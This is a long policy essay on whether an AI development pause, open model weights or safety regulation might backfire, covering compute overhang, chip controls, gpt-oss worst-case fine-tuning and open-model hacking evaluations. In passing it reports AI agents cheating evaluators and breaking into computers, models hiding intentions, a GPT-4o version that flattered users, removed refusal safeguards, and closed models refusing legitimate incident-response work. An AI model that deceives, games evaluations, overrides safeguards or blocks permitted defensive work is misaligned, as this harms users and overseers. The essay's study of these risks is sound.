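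OpenAI has used overhang as a reason to build AGI soon. In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (February 2023), Altman argued that doing so would probably make takeoff slower, because there would be less of a compute overhang. By that reasoning, a company should hesitate to expand the world's supply of AI chips, since AGI could improve faster with more chips. But OpenAI has been more than doubling the value of its compute each year. This suggests that fear of an overhang has had little influence on the company's spending, though it doesn't refute the argument.

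### Jet cars and battleships

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents. In a precedent, something external, such as a war or a law, had to interrupt a steady trend while an important input kept improving. Progress then had to return quickly to the trend once the interruption ended.

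Heninger found only one partial match, the land speed record. The Second World War stopped record-breaking in 1939, but engineers went on to develop the jet engine. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress followed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* identifies four sudden leaps by such cars, worth between 12 and 25 years of progress at earlier rates. But speeds didn't quite return to the old trend, and then progress stalled again. Heninger suspects that somebody would have put a jet engine in a car sooner if the record had mattered more.

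Readers suggested the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another precedent. It largely stopped the great powers from building battleships, while aircraft went on improving. The treaty system ended in 1936, and during the Second World War the United States built a huge fleet of aircraft carriers. By one set of figures, the US Navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11 million in 1945. Heninger decided not to trust the data, which mix warships with support vessels and seem to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Even if the figures are right, they show no similar surge for most of the other great powers. The United States was also building ships because it was at war, and it would have done so without an earlier treaty.

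The naval case is more useful as an example of how a pause might end. A country in a crisis can raise its spending very quickly, and in the table the jump grows from 2.9-fold to 31-fold only with spending on chips.

Heninger's search is weaker evidence than hundreds of graphs might suggest, because few of the technologies in them had an external pause, an input that kept improving and a sudden restart. He thinks such restarts are rare because governments seldom lift bans completely. For example, American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and then replaced the halt with strict guidelines. He adds that a ban drives away investors and talent, and that chips would improve more slowly if AI companies stopped buying so many. The loss of investors may matter less for an industry in which one company can raise $81 billion by selling shares. The effect on chips probably matters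 more now than when he wrote in 2023, because AI companies buy far more of them.

### Letting chips pile up on purpose

One proposal would create a compute overhang deliberately. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, has worked out a detailed version of the global slowdown that Alexander calls Plan A. In about 2030, America and China would agree to stop improving AI software just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, but they would keep building chips. Researchers could then make AI more capable by running larger models whose reasoning people can read, which is probably safer than inventing designs whose reasoning they can't.

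Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares these chips to firewood stacked around a fire. Under Plan A, compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and could be over within a day if it broke down in 2040. This would be worse than an ordinary overhang, which at most returns AI to the old trend, because people would have far less time to respond at the most dangerous stage than if nobody had made a deal.

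The plan relies on each side being able to destroy the other's chips. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. A government that caught its rival cheating would have to sacrifice its own data centres, and the rival might already have copied its best model to a safe place. The government would also be accepting a certain and enormous economic loss when people still disagreed about how dangerous the rival's AI was.

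The size of the original danger also matters. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much risk. But if the risk is only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, a failed Plan A could do great harm.

Forethought still sympathises with the plan but leans towards freezing chip production first and letting software advance slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to remove chips that were already making money. The drawback is that new software leaks more easily to secret projects than new hardware does.

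### Studying yesterday's models

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would weaken alignment research, because researchers learn by testing ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. During a pause they would have no models stronger than the existing ones, which at the time meant GPT-4. Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. She thought much of their theoretical work had achieved little and some had misled the field.

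Her objection is weaker now because, as Amodei also argues, today's models are much more useful to study. During a pause in 2023, researchers would have been studying systems that could barely act on their own. Now they could study agents that have cheated evaluators and broken into other companies' computers.

*AI pause the case for ASAP* questions the common view that the best time to pause is the last possible moment, when researchers would have the most advanced AI to study. Waiting is risky because nobody knows when that moment will be, and a pause that begins too late achieves nothing.

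Belrose's argument also supports a smaller benefit from pausing more clearly than it supports a harm. If progress resumes gradually, researchers will eventually have the same models they would have had without a pause, plus whatever they learned during it. They would be worse off only if they spent the pause developing bad theories, or if progress jumped when the pause ended and left them less time to study the next models.

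Whether a pause leaves the world in more danger depends partly on its design. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so he wants a pause to leave enough compute for AI systems to do much of the research. A rule that shut down all AI research would prevent this. A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* says a pause on frontier development needn't stop people from using and studying existing AI.

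### A pause that never ends

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He noted that some moratoriums, such as the one on recombinant DNA, are brief, while others become permanent. Germany suspended its older nuclear power stations for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to phase out nuclear power. Barnett also cited the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to a treaty in 1963, though the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961.

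Barnett expects governments to struggle to end a pause because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe. A model might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. He adds that governments would also be reluctant to restart because of the prospect of a sudden jump, and more reluctant the bigger that jump could be.

A single pause can't both last forever and end with a jump. Heninger observes that governments rarely lift bans completely, which makes a jump less likely but an endless pause more likely. The two objections would combine only if governments kept extending the pause for many years and then suddenly lost control of it, perhaps because a rival broke the agreement. That could easily be the worst outcome, because chips would have improved a lot during the long pause and developers could exploit all of that improvement at once.

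A pause could also end with different people building AI. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people who care mainly about catastrophic risks should oppose a pause. According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, his case is that AI is developing under better conditions than it might have, with little compute overhang, several companies competing, and democracies controlling the supply of chips. He argues that a pause would put all of these conditions at risk.

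Leicht explained the mechanism in a reply to that critique. He expects a pause to ruin the AI companies' finances, so that some of their chips would go to other uses. But everyone would know that advanced AI is possible, so governments and other groups would look for new ways to build it. They might find methods that need fewer chips and are therefore harder to monitor. America might not lead the next attempt, and armed forces rather than companies might run it.

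*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* rejects the comparison of a pause to drawing a new hand of cards, because a pause is meant to give time to improve the situation. It also questions whether the present situation is so good, given that competition between several companies drives the race, nobody has solved alignment, and it matters little who wins if the race ends in extinction.

Leicht is right that a pause would change who is able to build AI, but his account depends on the pause badly damaging the companies. A pause that let them keep selling existing models would do less damage, but they would also keep buying chips, which would make the jump at the end larger. A stricter pause would reduce the jump but make it harder to predict who restarts. Reducing either danger would increase the other unless planners also limited how many chips companies can buy.

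### Enforcing a pause

Barnett's other main objection is that only something like a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades. Training gets cheaper every year, so the authorities would eventually have to watch not just a few giant data centres but also small groups and individuals. Many countries would be tempted to break the agreement because doing so might make them immensely rich. Barnett fears that the habits of a surveillance state would outlast the pause.

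Alexander replied to fears of this kind on Astral Codex Ten by listing what Plan A would require. AI chip factories, companies that buy the chips and data centres that house them would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres would also publish basic facts about their training runs. Eventually the chips would contain software letting either America or China halt them. He compared these rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance to doctors, patients and pharmacies but haven't made the country a dictatorship.

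Alexander estimates that chip regulation would go from about as strict as in a typical American industry to stricter than in 95% of them. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent. The rules would not cover existing phones and laptops, because training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. He concedes that if production of consumer devices doubled, which he expects by the mid-2030s at current rates, governments might have to tax the devices or make manufacturers redesign their chips.

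How long such rules would be enough depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. At the rates used in the table, the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, so a training run that cost $1 billion when the pause began would cost about $1 million five years later. If the pause cut progress in algorithms to a quarter of its normal speed, the same drop in cost would take about 11 years. If it stopped that progress completely, the drop would come from better chips alone and take about 19 years.

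Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for a secret project. At recent rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause. He also thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips. Research on algorithms is much harder to detect, and he thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere would be far more frightening than chip controls.

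So Alexander's comparison seems fair for a pause of a few years, and Barnett's fears become more realistic as the pause gets longer. But waiting until the danger is obvious is also risky. *The Closing Window* argues that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI at all.

Carlsmith worries most about a different kind of oppression, the concentration of power over AI itself. AI companies could keep competing under a national regulator, which could approve their systems without building any, as regulators do with aircraft. But America and China would hardly trust an international body with their most valuable algorithms, because its staff might pass them to the other side. Instead, the two countries might have to share everything, merge their efforts into one project or let one dominant country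 enforce the rules. A pause that stopped all development would avoid this problem at first, but the problem would return as soon as anyone wanted permission to restart.

### Moving the chips instead

Larsen and Dean propose restraining AI research without stopping it. Companies would record how they use all their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures before publication. Companies would then limit the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The shares for detecting misuse and for other research, including safety research, each rise from 4% to 11%.

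Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year's delay assumes a stricter cap of 15%, beginning in January 2027. They call the estimate rough and aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

A company could probably move the chips back within days, since they would be in the same data centres and would only need different software. Raising researchers' share from 15% to 64% would give them 4.3 times as much compute and, by the square-root rule, let them work about twice as fast. That would only return them to the speed they would have had without the cap. They could exceed that speed only if the company had spent its extra income from customers on more chips.

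Because the cap is easy to reverse, little is lost by trying it, but it is also easy to break. A company that broke it openly would have to take compute away from its customers, who would notice, and one that broke it secretly would have to deceive its auditors. Neither safeguard would help much if a government decided to end the cap in a crisis, but the world would then be roughly a year behind where it would have been without the cap.

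Lifland and colleagues suggest another limit that would leave companies with little catching up to do if it ended. Companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training some time before, perhaps nine months. If the rule ended, they could immediately switch to their newest models, but their research tools would improve by only about nine months' worth of progress.

### How long is a pause worth?

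Even a perfectly run pause delays the benefits of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed this delay against the reduction in risk in a 2026 paper on the interests of people alive today, which Carlsmith summarises. If safe superintelligence could greatly extend lives, some of the people who die during each year of delay would otherwise have lived much longer. Continuing a pause is therefore worthwhile only while it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk people run by waiting. The speed at which the risk from AI falls matters more than its starting level. Bostrom concludes that a pause could be worthwhile for a few years at most, and not for a decade or more.

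The answer depends heavily on the risk of waiting. Bostrom puts the average person's chance of dying at 2.5% a year, because people have about 40 years left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.75%, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. He also assumes that causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, pose a 0.1% annual risk to civilisation's survival.

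Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and safety research halves it every two years. The risk falls by almost 6 percentage points in the first year, and by less each year after that. Bostrom's figure implies that the pause should end after about two and a half years. Carlsmith's figure for individuals implies about six years, and his figure for civilisation implies nearly 12. But if research halved the risk only every ten years, the risk would fall by 1.3 points in the first year, and Bostrom's figure implies that even a short pause would do more harm than good.

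Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations, and he thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would restrain AI for at least several years. The case for restraint would weaken if other dangers grew during the pause, for example if existing AI made it easier to create biological weapons. He would prefer governments to reweigh the pros and cons at each new level of capability instead of waiting for formal proof that AI is safe, because the other dangers continue in the meantime.

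## Do openly released model weights spread power or the means of harm?

Carlsmith's worry about concentrated power over AI is also the main argument for publishing model weights. If anyone can download a capable model, a few companies or governments can't decide alone who may use AI and for what. Outsiders can also examine the model for dangers and use it to defend themselves. The alleged backfire is that terrorists and criminals can download it too, and nobody can take it back.

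The bet on openly releasing model weights succeeds if models aren't yet much help to someone planning a catastrophe, or if defences improve as fast as attacks. Since OpenAI began, people have argued about how likely that is.

### The argument over OpenAI's name

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders planned to make whatever it built freely available. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good, so their AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract one AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

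Scott Alexander criticized this reasoning the same month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagined a Dr. Good, who tests an AI until sure it is safe, and a Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing. The most careless developer in the world would then determine how soon the AI is used. Alexander granted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he thought it reckless if AI improved quickly and was hard to control.

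OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted much of this in private. He wrote in an early email, which Willison (2024) reproduces, that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe AI. He expected OpenAI to become less open as powerful AI approached, but thought openness was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. AI safety researchers were also divided. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that many people had good reason to fear a small group building AGI and choosing its values.

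In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom separated the control problem, which is essentially alignment, from the political problem of getting the people who have advanced AI to use it for the common good. Openness helps with the political problem because it makes a small group less likely to control the future. But it makes the control problem harder, because developers who share their methods will finish close together. A team that needed six more months to add safeguards to a working AI might then have to give up its lead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead also made disaster more likely.

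Bostrom also doubted that having many AIs would protect people from harmful ones. The AIs might be copies of one design with the same flaw, and they might not act in humanity's interest. He favoured partial openness, in which developers share their safety methods and let outsiders supervise their plans.

These arguments were mostly about publishing code and ideas. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander describes himself as neutral on open weights. He says that in 2015 he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone who had them become a frontier lab. Progress turned out to depend on huge amounts of compute, so people who download a model can use it but can't easily build a better one. Open weights therefore threaten a careful lab's lead less than he had feared, and misuse is the larger worry.

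### What a developer gives up

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can watch for misuse, ban users and change or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published that August. People were soon downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall the copies.

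Safeguards are also much weaker once the weights are public. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can undo this training, and thousands of altered models are already in circulation. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 might resist manipulation through prompts better than other Chinese open models. It added that users who run such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

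Honest users benefit from the developer's loss of control. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody can withdraw a model the hospital relies on. Safety researchers can study the model's internals, which closed developers rarely allow. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier.

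### How much does one release add?

Much of what people fear from open models was possible before they existed. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
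2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Some, for example, showed that a model could give accurate information about dangerous germs but didn't establish whether it was already on the internet.

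They then applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, the adapted model takes little skill to use, and many of these models can run on a phone.

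The low figure for software flaws depended on two assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Both look less safe now than in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

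### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, after keeping its language models closed since GPT-2. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested what a determined attacker could do with it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Until then, developers had mostly measured how often a model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that attackers can alter.

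The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget who could not build such a model from scratch. They produced versions that almost never refused requests and trained them further in biology and hacking with OpenAI's best methods. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

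OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that threshold. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access.

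Training gpt-oss to hack achieved very little. Every version did worse than o3 overall, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. This supports Alexander's revised view, since a skilled team with plenty of money couldn't turn an open model into a frontier one, though a government with far more compute might do better.

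On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The researchers gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the other open models, so comparing the altered version with them probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open models even before the extra training.

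OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how these results informed the decision to release the model. The company asked whether attackers could bring the model up to the High threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Its safety advisers concluded from the tests that attackers couldn't reach the threshold, and the comparison with other open models suggested that the advance would be small. Wallace and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version of their paper that the new harm from the release is limited.

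The second answer depends on which other models exist. If the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models had stayed closed, gpt-oss, with the same scores, would have added a lot to what attackers could download. Each release also changes what the next one is compared with. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale, the best open model is at 60, and each new release improves on the last by 5 points. After eight releases, anyone can download a dangerous model, although no single release added more than 5 points.

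Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend also considering absolute risk. Marginal risk is the right measure of harm for one developer that can't influence the others. A government making a rule for all developers should compare the world with all their releases to the world with none. Open weights could backfire by that comparison even if each release looked harmless.

### How far behind are open models?

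The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that open models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring ten years of experience. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well.

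| Open model | Test | Closest match among Anthropic's closed models | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. But the simulated network has no defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

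*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers a stronger model that appeared soon afterwards, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. In 41 tasks that involved turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, which was the most serious result. The best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

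The agencies conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

UK AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November. But the institute cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, and Kimi K3 was still well short of the frontier in July.

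These figures are only for hacking, but the gap in general ability is similar. UK AISI puts it at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data, and Epoch AI's average for 2026 is four months. A short gap helps spread power, because the public never has to rely on models far behind the best, but it is bad for safety because defenders get little warning.

### What harm have people done with open models?

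People have already done serious harm with open image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This harm meets the marginal-risk test better than any other, because companies that host image models can block such requests and earlier software required more skill. It is terrible for the victims, but the argument over frontier models is mainly about a different kind of catastrophe.

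There is no comparable record of mass harm from open language models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) said that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but that this doesn't prove the models are safe. We would also expect to know less about the misuse of open models than of closed ones. OpenAI can report that criminals use its services because it can see what they ask for, but nobody sees what people do with a model on their own machines.

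In the best-documented incident of 2026, Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself against an attack by closed ones. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the attackers as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable OpenAI model. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's security team used the open model GLM-5.2 to help detect the attack and determine its extent because the guardrails of a leading American model interfered. The company complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its later report, covered by Fortune (2026), named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

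The incident proves that an open model can help a defender when closed ones won't, but not that open models help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it would do work that looks like hacking, and CAISI found that its safeguards also let it help develop attacks.

Alexander thinks society can wait for clearer evidence. He argues that politicians hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, once one has begun. AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small AI-assisted attack to lead governments to ban open weights before a huge one is possible. Most bioterrorists have also been incompetent, and the median attack he looked at killed no one. He would reserve political effort for the danger of an AI takeover, because a superintelligent AI would try not to give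 any warning.

A ban would come too late to affect models that people had already downloaded, but this doesn't defeat Alexander's argument if those models are fairly weak. The rarity of attacks is a bigger problem, as he acknowledges. Suppose somebody makes a serious attempt once a year on average, at random times. If open models took two years to go from slightly useful to extremely useful to attackers, the chance of no attempt in between, and so no warning, would be 14%. If they took six months, it would be 61%. For an attempt to serve as a warning, investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used an open model.

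Hacking fits his argument better, because attacks are frequent and companies can fix the flaws a given model finds. An open model from 2026 should therefore become less dangerous to well-maintained systems over time. Defences against biological weapons improve much more slowly, so the favoured scenario would have to last far longer in that case.

### Would closed weights concentrate power?

Defenders of open weights argue that secrecy is the strategy that backfires, because if only a few companies have the best models, they control a technology everybody else depends on. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of closed models alone decide what their models may do, while users of an open model can change its behaviour. Alexander, despite his doubts, says open weights could determine whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". In July 2026 more than a hundred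 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting open weights. Anthropic didn't sign it and said it supported open models that lack dangerous capabilities.

Some of this concentration has already happened. According to ORF Middle East, only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models that are best at hacking. The people who compile the lists can't know who will be attacked next, and most states and companies may have to build their defences on open models. This weakens UK AISI's argument that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, since organisations without access to the closed models can't use them to prepare. Giving more trusted defenders access would solve much of the problem without publishing any weights, but the companies would still choose whom to trust, so Buterin's complaint that every developer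 presents itself as the good guys applies here too.

Publishing weights spreads power less widely than its supporters sometimes suggest, because using the best models takes a lot of compute. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 of the 80-gigabyte chips Meta used to train Llama 2. Most people would have to pay a company to run Kimi K3 for them, and TechInformed reports that the model's licence requires some companies selling such access to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Bostrom foresaw that if everybody had the same algorithms, influence would depend more on compute, and so on existing wealth and power. The United States would therefore keep the advantage over China that Parrack describes, even if both countries had identical models.

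Open weights could even help a government replace disobedient officials with AI, which is the danger Barak describes. A company that hosts a model can refuse such a government access or revoke it later, but no one can revoke access once the government has downloaded the weights.

Openness still makes it harder for one company to gain a monopoly. A business, university or medium-sized country that can afford a few dozen chips has an alternative to the leading labs, even if relations with them go bad. But that alternative depends on other developers continuing to publish their models. Özcan and colleagues note doubts about whether China's government will keep allowing its companies to release their best ones.

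Keeping weak models secret prevents little harm, so it could backfire if it reduces competition or independent research even slightly. Strong models are harder to judge, because the benefit and the danger of releasing them grow together. A model that a small group could use to dominate a country is the kind that most needs a counterweight, but it would probably also be very useful to terrorists. Altman argued in 2015 that the good users would outnumber the bad ones. That argument works if stopping an attack is about as easy as making one but, as Bostrom observed, it fails if a technology lets one attacker do damage that thousands of defenders can't prevent, and the risk then grows with the number of people who have it.

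### Releasing models in stages

Developers have options between secrecy and immediate publication. In a staged release, a developer gradually gives more people access to a model and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. In a tiered system, developers never publish the weights of the most dangerous models.

Suppose that publishing a model lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if the model is harmless and raises it by 6 if the model is dangerous. If there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, immediate publication raises the risk by 0.4 points on average. Suppose instead that the developer hosts the model for a few months before publishing it. The delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, but testing exposes half of the dangerous models, which the developer then keeps closed. This policy lowers the risk by 0.12 points on average. A delay can therefore turn a harmful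 policy into a helpful one, even if testing misses half of the dangerous models.

The benefit depends on what developers can learn while they still control the model. Outside experts can test it, and companies can see what their customers try to do with it. But an attacker can wait until the weights are public, so a period without incidents is weak evidence that release is safe.

Moonshot did something like a staged release with Kimi K3, which it hosted from 16 July 2026 and planned to release as open weights by 27 July. The British and American agencies published their assessment on 23 July, but they ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Eleven days is much shorter than the four to seven months by which open models trail. Casper and colleagues found that none of the technical reports for the ten most downloaded open language models of 2025 mentioned staged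 release, though some developers may have practised it without saying so.

Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be. Most models could stay fully open. If a dangerous model had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download its weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict who can use their records. Other researchers could experiment with the model on a protected system without getting the weights.

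Only the protected system keeps the weights under the developer's control. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights still spread to the public. Licences are no substitute for that control, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the terms forbade it. If a model could help cause a catastrophe, one leak from a trusted laboratory would be enough to defeat the restrictions on access.

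Tiers also achieve little if only careful developers use them. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might be dangerously useful for making weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, an updated DeepSeek R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, was free to download. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if an equally dangerous model is about to become public, one company's restraint delays access by only a few months. Common standards would help more, though the tests they require would burden small developers of open models.

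Özcan and colleagues accept that the strongest models might eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, leaving most of the world without them. Whoever decided which researchers, companies and countries could use them would then hold power as concentrated as the power OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent. A rule that opened each model after a fixed period, unless independent testers found a specific danger, would at least require anyone who wanted to keep it closed to justify that decision.

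## Does AI safety regulation protect the largest companies?

Governments can require every developer of a dangerous model, open or closed, to test it, report accidents or get permission before release. Supporters expect such rules to work if regulators understand the risks and can bind the largest companies. Critics expect the rules to benefit the largest companies instead, by driving out small competitors and leaving a few companies with both the technology and influence over the officials who are supposed to control it.

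AI safety regulation could protect the largest companies in two ways. Complying with a law can cost small companies more in proportion to their size, even if nobody intends it. Large companies can also shape the law to suit themselves, which is called regulatory capture. Critics often treat these as the same problem, but a legislature can largely prevent the unequal costs by exempting small companies, and that exemption does not stop large companies from lobbying.

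### The same cost at two sizes

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs a company of any size $5 million a year for lawyers, auditors and testing. That is 25% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 million, and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. If both normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the small company's $2 million profit becomes a $3 million loss, while the large company's profit falls from $2 billion to $1.995 billion. Investors can work this out in advance, so some small companies will never start.

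An exemption for smaller companies changes the result. If the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the same $5 million is less than 1% of revenue for every company covered.

Other rules favour large companies without imposing a fixed cost. A moratorium on new data centres, for example, would protect companies that already have large ones. But some rules burden the leading companies most. A limit on the largest training runs affects only companies that could afford to exceed it.

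### How companies capture a regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. A later theory explains how this can happen even when a law's campaigners are sincere. Bans on selling alcohol on Sundays suited both Baptist preachers, who disapproved of drink, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and large AI companies to the bootleggers. It argues that the advocates make strict rules respectable and that the companies then use them to raise their rivals' costs.

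*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Thomas Metcalf, "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture", on why AI is especially prone to capture. The technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These are reasons to expect capture, but captured rules could be either too strict or too weak. A company that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to keep rivals out or to persuade the regulator that no rule is necessary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulations instead of seeking new barriers to competition.

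Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence. By this definition, a company isn't engaging in capture when it lobbies for a good law or gains from a bad law it had no part in.

Regulatory capture shuts out small companies if it produces strict rules that only the largest companies can satisfy, but not if it weakens the rules for everyone. Evidence that large companies are watering down safety laws is therefore evidence of capture, but not of a barrier against small rivals.

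### When would entrenchment make AI more dangerous?

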